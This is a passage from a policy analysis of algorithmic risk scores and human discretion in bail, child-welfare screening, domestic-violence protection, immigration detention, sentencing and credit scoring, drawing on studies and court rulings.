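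New York City judges are stricter than the city's release assessment. The assessment predicts only whether people will come to court, because state law doesn't let judges set bail on the grounds that someone is dangerous. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) compares its recommendations with 251,917 decisions from 2021 to 2023.

| Charge | Tool recommended release on recognizance | Judges granted it, all cases | Judges granted it when recommended |
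|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 25% | 30% |
| Other felony | 77% | 42% | 51% |
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 78% | 83% |

The 83 percent for misdemeanours is weak evidence that judges followed the tool's advice, because they granted release on recognizance in 78 percent of all misdemeanour cases. Judges who never read the advice and released people at random at that rate would still have matched 78 percent of the recommendations for release. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether judges looked at the tool.

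For gun and other weapons charges classed as violent felonies, judges followed only 11 percent of recommendations for release on recognizance, compared with 48 percent for assault. This was close to an exclusion, though no written rule required it. The difference is hard to justify by the risk of missing court. Among people who were recommended for release on recognizance and then released, 92 percent of those charged with violent felonies came to every court date, compared with 90 percent overall. Judges had chosen whom to release, so the rate might have been lower if they had released everyone. But Goh and colleagues cite a study of 2022 cases in which felony weapons charges were associated with better attendance after adjusting for other factors.

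Judges were probably thinking about whether the defendant was dangerous. Since 2022, state law has required them to consider any history of using or possessing guns and whether the alleged crime caused serious harm, although the purpose of the decision is still supposed to be getting the person back to court.

The New York tool also contains something like a bump-up. It scores people from 0 to 25, and higher scores mean they are more likely to attend court. For scores from 12 to 18, the recommendation can be stricter if the charge is a felony, and stricter still if the felony is violent. The designers assumed that judges would want more assurance before releasing people on serious charges. Supporters of fixed rules argue that such concessions keep judges' trust, but judges still rejected 70 percent of the recommendations for release on recognizance in violent felony cases. Adherence might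 have been lower without the concession, since the tool would have recommended release for more people with middling scores.

Discretion also produced the unequal treatment that written rules are supposed to prevent. In felony cases not classed as violent, judges followed 72 percent of recommendations for release on recognizance in the Bronx and about 40 percent in Manhattan. In violent felony cases, they followed 43 percent of these recommendations for white defendants and 26 percent for Black defendants, although the tool had recommended release at almost the same rate for both groups. About half of that gap remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences. They attribute part of the gap to judges giving extra weight to criminal records and unstable housing, which the tool had already counted. Federal probation officers made the same mistake of counting factors twice when they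 overrode their own tool.

### The Dane County trial

A judge can agree with advice without reading it, so adherence doesn't show whether the advice changed the decision. Finding that out requires a comparison with similar cases in which the judge had no advice. Dane County, Wisconsin, allowed this comparison by running the first randomised trial of the PSA.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that ran from the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered each case as it arrived. Staff gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the record they were based on if the number was even, and no printout if it was odd. In both groups, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and heard from the lawyers.

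The main choice was between a signature bond (a promise to return) and cash bail. "The judge" was usually a court commissioner, and The Practice's *Judging from Empirical Research* (2017) reports that a single commissioner handled the vast majority of these hearings. The trial therefore largely tested how one person used the PSA.

Nearly the same share of people got signature bonds with and without the printout. In an early analysis of 1,891 cases, 705 of the 943 people in the group without it got them, as did 705 of the 948 in the group with it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) also counted how often decisions matched the recommendation, since researchers could work out the recommendation for both groups.

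| Recommendation | Cash bail required, no printout | Cash bail required, with printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |

The advice made decisions more lenient for some people and stricter for others, and the two effects cancelled out in the total. Overall agreement rose from about 70 percent to about 75 percent.

The final results, reported in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), are similar. Judges' decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations when they had the printout. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5, for instance, 58 percent got signature bonds without the printout and 45 percent with it. The rate of new criminal activity was 27 percent without the printout and 28 percent with it, a gap that could easily be chance. There was also no significant change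 in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call best guesses. The PSA may not have distinguished risk well in Dane County, where people with high missed-court scores missed court only somewhat more often than people with low ones. Bail itself may also have had little effect, since they estimate that only about 5 percent of people would behave differently depending on whether they got cash bail or a signature bond.

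If that estimate is right, the trial could hardly have detected an effect. Suppose the printout changed the bail decision in 6 of every 100 cases, which is roughly how much agreement rose. If 5 percent of those people responded to the change, the outcome would differ in only 3 of every 1,000 cases.

The same arithmetic applies to fixed rules. Dane County's framework automatically recommended cash bail for certain serious charges. If cash bail rarely changes what people do, those rules can't have prevented much crime, however dangerous the defendants were. A rule that leads to detention could prevent more, because a person in jail can't commit a crime in the community.

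### Advice in Utah and Kentucky

A second trial, in four Utah counties, tested the PSA where judges were much stricter than its recommendations. Judges there made the first release decision from a file, without a hearing or arguments from lawyers. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 first arrests from the trial. The local framework recommended release on recognizance in about two-thirds of them. The published counts imply that judges granted it in about 20 percent of those cases when they hadn't seen the recommendation and 28 percent when they had.

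Advice for cash bail in the Dane County trial and advice for release in the Utah trial each changed the decision for about eight or nine of every 100 people it applied to. These figures cover recommendations of every kind, so they are only a rough guide to the effect of exclusions. But they suggest that printing "Release Not Recommended" for every robbery defendant would change some decisions and leave most as they were. That is some evidence against both the criticism that such a rule adds nothing judges couldn't see for themselves and the view that it is the main reason people stay in jail.

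Advice can influence a judge who learns nothing new from it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a recommendation as a default that the decision-maker is worse off for rejecting, such as a high-risk rating that a judge hesitates to overrule. An exclusion could influence a judge in this way, since the judge already knows the charge.

Kentucky's experience supports this idea but also suggests that the influence can fade. According to The Intercept (2020), Kentucky became one of the first states to require judges to use a risk assessment in pretrial decisions in 2011. The recommendations that Albright studied there swayed judges who already knew each defendant's risk category. But according to Esthappan's summary of Megan Stevenson's 2018 evaluation, Kentucky judges' use of the assessments rose sharply, then fell just as sharply when official support waned.

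The two findings are compatible because Albright found that the recommendation mattered in close cases, while Stevenson tracked judges' habits over time. If a court replaces exclusions with a score and some training, its judges might return to their old view of robbery within a few years. Kentucky later avoided this problem for many minor charges by releasing people automatically, before a judge saw the case.

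### Whether judges improve on the recommendation

Low adherence would be a good sign if judges had good reasons for departing from the advice. A judge may know that a robbery victim has withdrawn the accusation, or that a defendant with a low score has threatened a witness. To find out whether departures help, researchers need to know how defendants would have behaved if the judge had followed the advice.

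The Dane County trial avoids part of this problem by dividing cases at random. Nobody can observe what people given cash bail would have done on a signature bond, but both groups should contain about the same share of people who would be arrested again on one. If fewer of those people get signature bonds in one group, more of them must get cash bail in that group.

The early data show how this works:

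| Signature bond, and then | No printout (943 cases) | With printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 211 | 202 |
| No new arrest | 494 | 503 |

For every 1,000 cases, the group with the printout had about 11 fewer signature bonds followed by an arrest. It also had about 7 more signature bonds with no later arrest, which means about 7 fewer people had to post bail needlessly. Together that would be about 18 fewer mistakes per 1,000 decisions, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed a slightly updated version of the data and found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of the bail decisions.

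They also found that following every recommendation would have been worse than leaving the decision to the commissioner, because it would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. This favors discretion, but it doesn't show that the commissioner predicted risk better than the score. The recommendations came from the county's framework, which included the automatic rules for serious charges and was generally stricter than the commissioner. The framework may have done badly because it recommended cash bail too often, even if the score ranked people roughly correctly by risk.

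The result also depends on how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other. For violent crime, the 2024 version of the study found the commissioner's decisions clearly better if a signature bond followed by a violent arrest was considered up to about three times as bad as an unnecessary demand for bail. At higher ratios, which many people would choose, the data were not enough to show which was better.

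### When judges override an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examines bail decisions in one US city. There, 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang also had to infer what detained people would have done, but they had no randomised trial. Studies of this kind rely on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random, and on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose three judges each see 100 similar people with the same risk score:

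| Judge | Released | Missed court or arrested again |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60 | 6 |
| Moderate | 80 | 10 |
| Lenient | 90 | 12 |
| Imaginary judge who releases everyone | 100 | 14 (projected) |

Each ten additional releases lead to two additional failures. If that pattern continues, releasing all 100 people would lead to 14 failures. About 8 of the strict judge's 40 detainees would then have failed if released, a rate of 20 percent, compared with 10 percent among the people that judge released. So this judge is picking out riskier people within the group.

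Repeating the calculation for every score gives an estimate of what would happen if a court released people strictly in order of their scores. Researchers can compare this estimate with the results of a real judge who releases the same number of people. A judge who often detains people with low scores and releases people with high ones must be right about those people to match the algorithm's results.

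The projection is most reliable when at least one judge releases nearly everyone. It would be much less reliable for murder, because even the most lenient judge probably detains most people charged with it. The method therefore works least well for the charges where an exclusion is easiest to justify.

The other 10 percent of judges were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm when they overrode it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* gives suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to prominent events. Esthappan notes in his review of the research that judges in general became more likely to be harsher than the algorithm recommended after events such as the arrest of an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime while on release.

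Supporters of fixed rules could take this as a reason to limit discretion, but legislators react to such events too. North Carolina passed its presumption against release within weeks of the killing of Iryna Zarutska. A statute stays in force until someone changes it, whereas a judge's reaction may wear off.

The finding is also a comparison between judges and an algorithm, so it doesn't show that judges do worse than a charge-based exclusion would. If anything, it supports making the score harder to override, whereas an exclusion discards the score for everyone facing the charge. A judge who detains someone because a repeat of the crime would be terrible, though unlikely, may look inaccurate in a study like this without having misjudged the risk.

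The results from Dane County and from this city may not conflict. The Dane County results mainly concern a single commissioner, who could have been among the better judges, and compare that person with a strict local framework. The city results compare many judges with an algorithm. Together they suggest that the value of discretion depends heavily on who has it, which is hard to account for in a court-wide policy.

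### Which cases judges treat as exceptions

Bechtel and colleagues review survey research in which about 80 percent of judges who use the PSA say that it always or often informs their decisions. The 27 judges Esthappan interviewed used the scores but chose when to do so, which helps explain how adherence can be low despite those survey answers.

One judge, referred to as Judge Williams, found scores useful when they were very high or very low, but not when they were in the middle. Judge Brown said the score helped most when he had no time to read the file. That may happen often, since court staff and lawyers most often said that a hearing lasts five minutes. A score can be valuable when a judge has so little time, but the judge is then less able to notice when it is wrong.

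Most of the judges thought it acceptable to depart from a score that didn't fit their view of a serious charge, and several described certain charges as exceptions. These exceptions are unwritten exclusions, much like the New York judges' treatment of gun cases. The judge who detained the man accused of a battery with an extended magazine had told Esthappan months earlier that such weapons were "straight up killing machines".

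The same judge also set aside scores that she considered too high. She described a 62-year-old with a long record who was charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine. Pretrial staff recommended maximum conditions or electronic monitoring, and she refused. "You cannot be rote", she told Esthappan. An advantage of discretion over a list of excluded charges is that a judge can decide a charge is too trivial to justify what the score suggests. San Francisco's exclusions and bump-ups could only make a recommendation stricter.

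It is unclear how often judges use the charge in a defendant's favour. Esthappan interviewed 44 percent of the judges then assigned to these hearings in four courts, a high share for this kind of research, but interviews can't show how often judges do what they describe. Judges also have more reason to depart from low scores than from high ones, because they fear being blamed for a release that goes wrong.

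### The federal presumption of detention

Judges can set aside some rules based on the charge. The federal presumption of detention is a good test of whether they do, because it has existed since 1984 and covers a large share of cases. Austin, Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp, in *The Presumption for Detention Statute's Relationship to Release Rates Revisited*, found that it applied to about 43 percent of federal cases in the 2022 fiscal year. Their figures exclude undocumented noncitizens, whom immigration authorities often hold anyway. The charge and the potential sentence are enough to trigger the presumption. Most drug cases qualify, as do most sex offence cases involving low-risk defendants, but most weapons cases don't.

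Legally, the presumption is weak. The defendant has to offer only "some" evidence against it, and the government must still persuade the judge that no conditions of release would be adequate. Even if the defendant offers nothing, the presumption isn't enough by itself to justify detention.

Austin's 2017 study described a much stronger presumption, under which defendants had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that they were safe to release. The 2024 article corrects this. If someone who worked in the federal pretrial system and studied the presumption could misread it, other officials may also have treated it as stronger than it is.

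Federal pretrial officers use the Pretrial Risk Assessment, which sorts people into five categories. Austin and colleagues used it to compare people at similar risk whose cases began between fiscal years 2016 and 2022.

| Risk category | Released, no presumption | Released, presumption | New arrest, no presumption | New arrest, presumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 86% | 64% | 2.7% | 3.4% |
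| 2 | 71% | 55% | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 49% | 43% | 11.2% | 8.9% |
| 4 | 27% | 26% | 16.4% | 13.0% |
| 5 (highest) | 14% | 16% | 18.7% | 16.3% |

The presumption doesn't bind judges, who released almost two-thirds of the lowest-risk people it covered. But people in that category were more than two and a half times as likely to be detained if the presumption applied to them. The 2017 study had found a similar gap, with release rates of 68 percent for people covered by the presumption and 94 percent for others. A low-risk defendant should have little trouble producing "some" evidence, so the presumption would probably make little difference to this group if judges applied it as written.

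The pattern resembles the effect of an exclusion, which changes the recommendation most for people with the lowest scores. Judges detained most of the highest-risk defendants with or without a presumption. There was little sign that the score had missed a danger among the low-risk people covered by the presumption. Once released, they were about as likely as others in their risk category to miss court, and 0.4 percent of each group were arrested for a new violent offense. But as in Virginia, nobody knows how the detained defendants would have behaved if released.

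It is hard to say how much of the gap the presumption caused. In the lowest-risk category, people without a presumption were mostly accused of property offences, while those with one were mostly accused of drug or sex offences. Judges might well detain more people accused of sex offences even if Congress had not created the presumption.

The study contains a hint that judges respond to the seriousness of a charge whether or not a presumption applies. For some violent offences, the presumption applies only if, say, the defendant used a gun, and the researchers couldn't tell from the statute charged whether it applied. Judges released only 58 percent of the lowest-risk people in these uncertain cases, compared with 64 percent of those to whom the presumption definitely applied. Uncertain cases also had the lowest release rate in the other four risk categories.

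Austin and colleagues report that the overall pattern didn't change when they adjusted for the type of offence. But the presumption covers 92 percent or more of drug cases in every category except the lowest, so there are few drug defendants without it to compare against. Austin and colleagues also blame the 1984 law for the fall in federal release rates, from 76 percent in 1983 to 47 percent in 2024 (the later figure excludes undocumented noncitizens). The presumption can't be the only cause, because release has also become less common among low-risk people it doesn't cover.

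National policy forbids the officers who advise federal judges from considering the presumption, the strength of the evidence or the circumstances of the offence. Yet among the lowest-risk people, they recommended release for 94 percent of those without a presumption and only 67 percent of those with one, a wider gap than in the judges' own decisions. Either the officers applied the presumption despite the policy, or they were reacting to the charges themselves. In both cases, the judges received advice that already gave weight to the charge, and might then have counted it again by applying the presumption.

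The difference continued after release. The lowest-risk people under a presumption had an average of 11.7 special conditions, compared with 6.5 for others in their category. Courts revoked the release of 14 percent of them for breaking conditions, compared with 2 percent of the others, although both groups had similar rates of new arrests and missed court dates. Those under a presumption may have been less willing to follow rules, but having nearly twice as many conditions also gave them more opportunities to break one.

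Giving judges the risk score might help low-risk defendants overcome the presumption, but most federal judges don't see the score. Only about 14 districts include it in their bail reports, in different formats. A district could test this much as Dane County did, by including the score in a randomly chosen half of its reports and comparing how many low-risk people judges released with and without it.

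## Fixed rules and discretion in other scoring systems

Child protection agencies, police forces, immigration authorities and lenders also attach rules to scores. Some of their records show things that bail data rarely can, including how staff react to a wrong score and what happens when officials rewrite a tool to match decisions they already make. Federal sentencing has no automated score, but there is a long record of what judges did after its detailed rules stopped being binding.

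### Reports of child abuse in Allegheny County

When someone calls Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to report possible child abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given screeners a score from 1 to 20, based on an estimate of how likely a judge is to remove a child from the home within two years. The tool makes this estimate from government records on the family, including past reports, welfare use and criminal cases.

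In Allegheny County, the law requires an investigation of some allegations, such as bodily injury and sexual abuse, whatever the score on the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The county also has its own rule, which depends on the score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the tool's first version, in which a report became a "mandatory screen-in" if any child scored 18 or more for removal. Despite the label, a screener could still close the report with a supervisor's approval. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) describes investigation as the default in these cases, not an obligation.

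The county has since changed the rule. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Predictive Risk Algorithms* (2024), a score of 18 to 20 now makes investigation the default only if the household includes a child under 16. If the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least 7, the default is to close the report. Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do. Investigators never see the score, so they can't count it a second time.

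De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a period when a software fault made the system read some records as zero, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low, usually by a little. Screeners investigated 66 percent of all reports with the mandatory label, but 57 percent of those that had it by mistake. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of reports if the correct score was higher, and about 30 percent otherwise. They had usually noticed a real problem, since more than half of the investigated reports with scores that were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15 percent of the others.

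The screeners had heard the call and could look up the original records, so they were probably reacting to facts that a correct score would have reflected, rather than recognising the scores as faulty. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that these screeners had learned the job before the tool existed, and ask whether later recruits would do as well. The result is also less impressive at the top of the scale, where most mistaken labels still led to an investigation.

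The default changed screeners' decisions. Among reports whose correct score called for the label, the share investigated rose from 58 percent before the tool to 71 percent afterwards. The overall share stayed at about 45 percent, so screeners were investigating different families rather than more of them. But they still closed about a third of labelled reports, which means the "mandatory" rule worked more like strong advice. Even so, according to the county's summary, some screeners told researchers that they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it.

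### Race and the Allegheny tool

In 2022, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues reported that Allegheny County's screeners had narrowed the racial gap that the tool would have produced on its own, although critics of discretion worry that it lets prejudice into decisions. After the county sent the researchers better data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the work in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

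| Children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Screeners using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The main finding still held. The original paper had put the gap at 20 points for the tool alone and 9 for screeners using it. The tool alone had first appeared 4.5 points more accurate than screeners using it, but with the new data it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their analysis can show which is better.

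The comparison with the tool alone is also of limited relevance because it assumes that the county would investigate every child rated high risk, well over half of those reported. The county's mandatory label covered far fewer, 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of white children, a gap of 11.7 points. The gap for screeners using the tool was almost the same as before they had it. The figures suggest that discretion stopped the tool from widening the gap, but not that screeners and the tool together reduced it by much.

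In later research, Rittenhouse and colleagues (2023), whose results the county summarises, estimated that the tool cut the racial gap in investigations by 46 percent overall, and from 10.6 to 1.8 points for the highest-risk reports. They compared changes in the gap among reports the tool scored with changes among reports it didn't affect. Two of these researchers had helped build the tool, which is a reason for caution, but a randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado, found a reduction of 50 percent. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that seeing the score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children.

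These results don't contradict those of Stapleton and colleagues. One comparison is between screeners with and without a score, and the other is between screeners and a score applied automatically. Screeners with a score can produce a smaller gap than either screeners without one or the score alone.

Concern about race has nevertheless affected other agencies. Oregon stopped using a similar algorithm and California abandoned plans for one, according to *AFST Disparities*, an early version of the study by Rittenhouse and colleagues. Allegheny County kept its tool, and in October 2026 its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* web page still described the tool as supporting professional judgement, not replacing it.

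### Domestic violence ratings in Spain

Spanish police use the VioGén system to decide how much protection to give a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner. The system calculates a risk level by adding up questionnaire answers with fixed weights. Officers then choose from a set of protective measures for that level. For the lowest ratings, they check on the woman discreetly from time to time, and for the highest they give her an alarm button, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*.

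Officers can raise the rating if they think the danger is greater than it indicates. AlgorithmWatch, The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) and Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk* all describe this power, but none mentions a power to lower the rating. A 2014 study found that officers kept the automatic result in 95 percent of cases, and officials gave The New York Times the same figure a decade later.

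Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, concludes that the system in effect determines which protection each woman gets. That may be true, but the 95 percent figure doesn't prove it, because officers may simply agree with most ratings. They may also influence the rating earlier, when they answer the questionnaire, as pretrial officers in Virginia sometimes did.

Accepting a low rating can be dangerous. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of the Times report, says that since 2007 partners or former partners had killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. In a judicial review of 98 of the killings, 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk.

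The ratings may still be useful despite the second figure, because most women may get low ratings. Eticas reports that 45 percent get the lowest one. If 80 percent get one of the two lowest, that group would account for 55 killings and the other 20 percent for 43, so the risk for each woman in the smaller group would be about three times as high. The true difference could be larger, since women with high ratings also get more protection. But the 55 killings show that women can die if police treat a low rating as meaning they are safe.

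It is harder to tell whether officers are right when they do raise a rating. Researchers would need to compare women whose rating an officer raised with women who started with the same rating and kept it, as Cohen and colleagues did for people on federal supervision. The Markup noted criticism that the researchers who evaluated VioGén worked with the Spanish government. Eticas (2024) says it asked the interior ministry for information in 2018, and it later audited the system from outside.

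Spain introduced a revised version, VioGén 2, in January 2025. It dropped the lowest rating, so every woman who makes a report now starts at "low" or above. This is a cautious fixed rule, similar to a bump-up for everyone at the bottom of the scale.

### The immigration detention tool

U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment when it arrests someone it may deport. The tool rates the person's danger to the public and risk of flight as low, medium or high, and combines the two ratings into a recommendation. A supervisor can then accept or change it in either direction. Evans and Koulish (2020), who spent years obtaining the rules through information requests and a lawsuit, trace in *Manipulating Risk* how the agency altered them:

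| Danger and flight risk | From July 2012 | From January 2014 | From February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low danger, medium flight risk | Supervisor decides | Release | Supervisor decides |
| Low danger, high flight risk | Detain, bond possible | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
| Both medium | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Detain |
| High danger, low flight risk | Detain, bond possible | Detain, bond possible | Detain |

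The 2014 grid was more lenient in some cells, but ICE also changed the points that determined a person's ratings. Supervisors had often overridden recommendations to release people with criminal records, so ICE lowered the threshold for medium danger and raised the severity of drug possession, expecting a fall in "the number of times supervisors need to override" the tool. The tool no longer recommended release for someone with a single drug possession charge in the past five years. ICE also made petty theft and illegal re-entry count for less. Evans and Koulish found that the changes followed supervisors' decisions, not evidence that people with low ratings had gone on to commit crimes. They also asked for data supporting the choice of factors and weights, and received none.

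This kind of change can make a tool look better without improving it. Suppose the tool recommends releasing 100 people with one drug charge, and supervisors detain 30 of them. The agency records 30 overrides. If it moves all 100 people to "supervisor decides" and supervisors detain the same 30, it records no overrides. The federal guidance on pretrial grids carries the same risk because it treats frequent departures as a reason to rebuild agreement or change the matrix. A court should check outcomes before it changes a grid to match its judges' decisions.

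Some of the tool's points closely resembled charge-based rules. A charge of drunk driving counted as much towards the danger rating as kidnapping or intentional homicide. Yet when ICE decided how securely to house a detained person, it removed those extra points and treated drunk driving as a lesser offence. If the points had measured danger, ICE would have had little reason to drop them once the person was in custody.

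The 2015 version tied the flight rating to the government's priorities for deportation. It gave 14 points to anyone who had entered the country after January 1, 2014, and 9 points were enough for a high rating. The agency also stopped recommending bond for anyone. In 2017, it stopped the tool from recommending release. After that, an officer had to override the tool to release even someone with the lowest possible ratings, according to the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU).

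Before the 2017 change, ICE's New York office released about 47 percent of the people it rated low risk, but that fell to 4 percent over the next two years, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* (2022). The Bronx Defenders and NYCLU sued in 2020 and won an injunction requiring ICE to consider release in every case. In a brief that December, NYCLU (2020) told the court that ICE was still using the 2017 version of the tool.

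In a March 2022 settlement, ICE promised individual decisions, training for officers and regular reports. Judge Alvin Hellerstein reviewed the figures in mid-2025, found no meaningful change and ordered the agency to comply, Newsday reported.

| All cases at ICE's New York office | Released | Bond set |
|---|---|---|
| January 2013 to June 2017 | About 16% | About 13% |
| June 2017 to September 2019 | Under 2% | 0.1% |
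| March 2022 to February 2025 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The first two rows fit the view that removing the option caused the fall, although a new administration also began a stricter detention policy that year. The third row fits it less well, because officers then had a legal duty to consider release, for most of the period under a different president, and still released almost nobody. The people ICE arrested may have changed, but the figures suggest that the tool reflected a policy of detention at least as much as it caused one. Restoring the old recommendation might therefore have achieved little by itself.

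Hellerstein's order required a compliance plan and extended the monitoring by a day for each day ICE failed to comply, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*. The tool remained in use after these disputes. A November 2025 government filing in a separate case, *Notice of Certificate of Compliance* (2025), included a column for the tool's final decision on each detained person.

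### Detention after an arrest for theft

Supervisors can override the immigration tool, but the Laken Riley Act, which took effect in January 2025, gives officials no discretion. Congress named it after a 22-year-old nursing student killed in Georgia by a Venezuelan man whom police had earlier cited for shoplifting.

The U.S. Congress' *Laken Riley Act* (2025) requires the government to detain certain noncitizens who are arrested for, charged with or convicted of burglary, theft, larceny, shoplifting, assaulting a law enforcement officer, or any crime that causes death or serious bodily injury, or who admit to such a crime. It applies to people who entered the country without permission, used fraud to get in or lack valid documents. Before the Act, mandatory detention on criminal grounds required a conviction or conduct that made the person deportable or inadmissible, as ILRC's *Understanding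 Mandatory Detention* (2025) explains. Immigration officials warned that the law could affect 60,000 people, according to Axios' *What to know about the Laken Riley Act* (2025).

An arresting officer therefore has even more influence than under San Francisco's exclusions. An arrest for shoplifting counts even if prosecutors never file a charge. The Act also lets a state sue the federal government over a release that costs the state or its residents more than $100. It creates no similar claim for needless detention, so the detained person has to petition a court under older law.

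One such petition came from an 18-year-old whom Massachusetts police arrested for shoplifting on July 4, 2025. Immigration officers took him into custody as he left the police station. He had no criminal record and prosecutors had not charged him, but ICE held him for more than two months without a bond hearing. In September, Judge Indira Talwani ruled that detaining him solely because of the arrest violated due process. The ACLU of Massachusetts said this was apparently the first decision on the question.

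Other detained people have won because their charge wasn't on the list. A woman accused of assaulting a co-worker won her case in June 2026 after the government conceded that the injuries, though "obviously serious in a general sense", didn't meet Massachusetts's definition of serious bodily injury (*Order Granting Petition for Writ of Habeas Corpus*, 2026). The Act borrows its definitions from local law, so the same injury could require detention in one state and not in another. In another case, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire held that a dropped drug conspiracy charge wasn't on the list.

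These disputes may matter less if the Supreme Court accepts a much broader rule. The Trump administration argues that a 1996 law already requires detention without bond hearings for people who entered illegally, even if police have never arrested them. Most appeals courts to consider the policy have rejected it, but two have accepted it. The Supreme Court agreed on October 1, 2026, to decide the question, according to the Associated Press' *Supreme Court grants review of Trump administration's mandatory detention policy for immigrants* (2026). Latin Times reported that a judge who rejected the policy asked why Congress would have needed the Laken Riley Act's list if the government could already detain everyone.

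The court had also agreed in June to decide whether people in mandatory detention because of criminal convictions must get a bond hearing when their detention becomes unreasonably long, according to Law360's *Justices To Review Bond For Detained Noncitizens*.

### Federal sentencing after Booker

Until 2005, federal judges had to follow sentencing guidelines based on a grid. The grid combines 43 levels of offence seriousness with six categories of criminal history. Each cell gives a range in months, and judges could sentence outside it only for limited reasons.

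A jury found Freddie Booker guilty of possessing enough crack cocaine for a sentencing range of 210 to 262 months. The judge then found that Booker had also possessed a much larger amount and had obstructed justice. Those findings raised the range to between 30 years and life, and the judge sentenced him to 30 years. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that mandatory increases based on facts the jury hadn't found violated the right to a jury trial. To fix this, the Court made the guidelines advisory. Judges still have to calculate the range, but they can sentence above or below it, subject to review on appeal.

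*Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2014) linked almost 400,000 defendants to their judges and found that differences between judges' sentences had doubled since the guidelines became advisory. Courts generally assign cases to judges at random, so large differences between colleagues' average sentences must come mostly from the judges. Judges appointed after that change departed from the guidelines more readily than those who had once had to follow them. If a court abolishes its exclusions, experienced judges might similarly keep to the old rule while new ones drop it.

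Researchers disagree about whether *Booker* widened the racial gap in sentences. In a 2012 report, the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines, found that the gap between Black and white men's sentences had grown after the ruling. In *Free at Last?*, Yang (2015) also found that Black defendants' sentences rose by about two months relative to those of white defendants, or 4 percent of the average sentence. But in *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity*, Starr and Rehavi (2013) found no evidence that the ruling had increased the gap.

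The disagreement is partly about where to start measuring. The Commission compared people with the same recommended range, but that range depends on which charges prosecutors bring and which facts they agree to in plea bargains. Suppose two men commit the same drug crime while carrying guns, and prosecutors add a gun charge with a five-year mandatory minimum for only one of them. A study that compares only people with the same charges would miss the difference. Starr and Rehavi followed cases from arrest to avoid this problem and tried to separate the effect of *Booker* from earlier trends. Yang found that after the ruling, prosecutors charged Black defendants with longer mandatory minimums, which suggests that some of the discretion moved from judges to prosecutors.

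The evidence that advisory rules made judges less consistent is therefore stronger than the evidence that they increased racial disparities in sentencing. The guidelines remain advisory. In November 2025 the Commission removed most of the manual's formal grounds for departure, leaving judges to weigh those circumstances under the general sentencing statute.

### When a credit score is the decision

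A score can also act as a rule when the official or company receiving it almost always follows it. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, sells lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. After a lender received a poor score for one applicant and refused the loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information, treated the weights as a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

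Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally gives people a right not to face significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. If only the lender's final decision counted, the credit agency that produced the score could avoid the law's requirements, and the lender might be unable to explain a calculation it had never seen.

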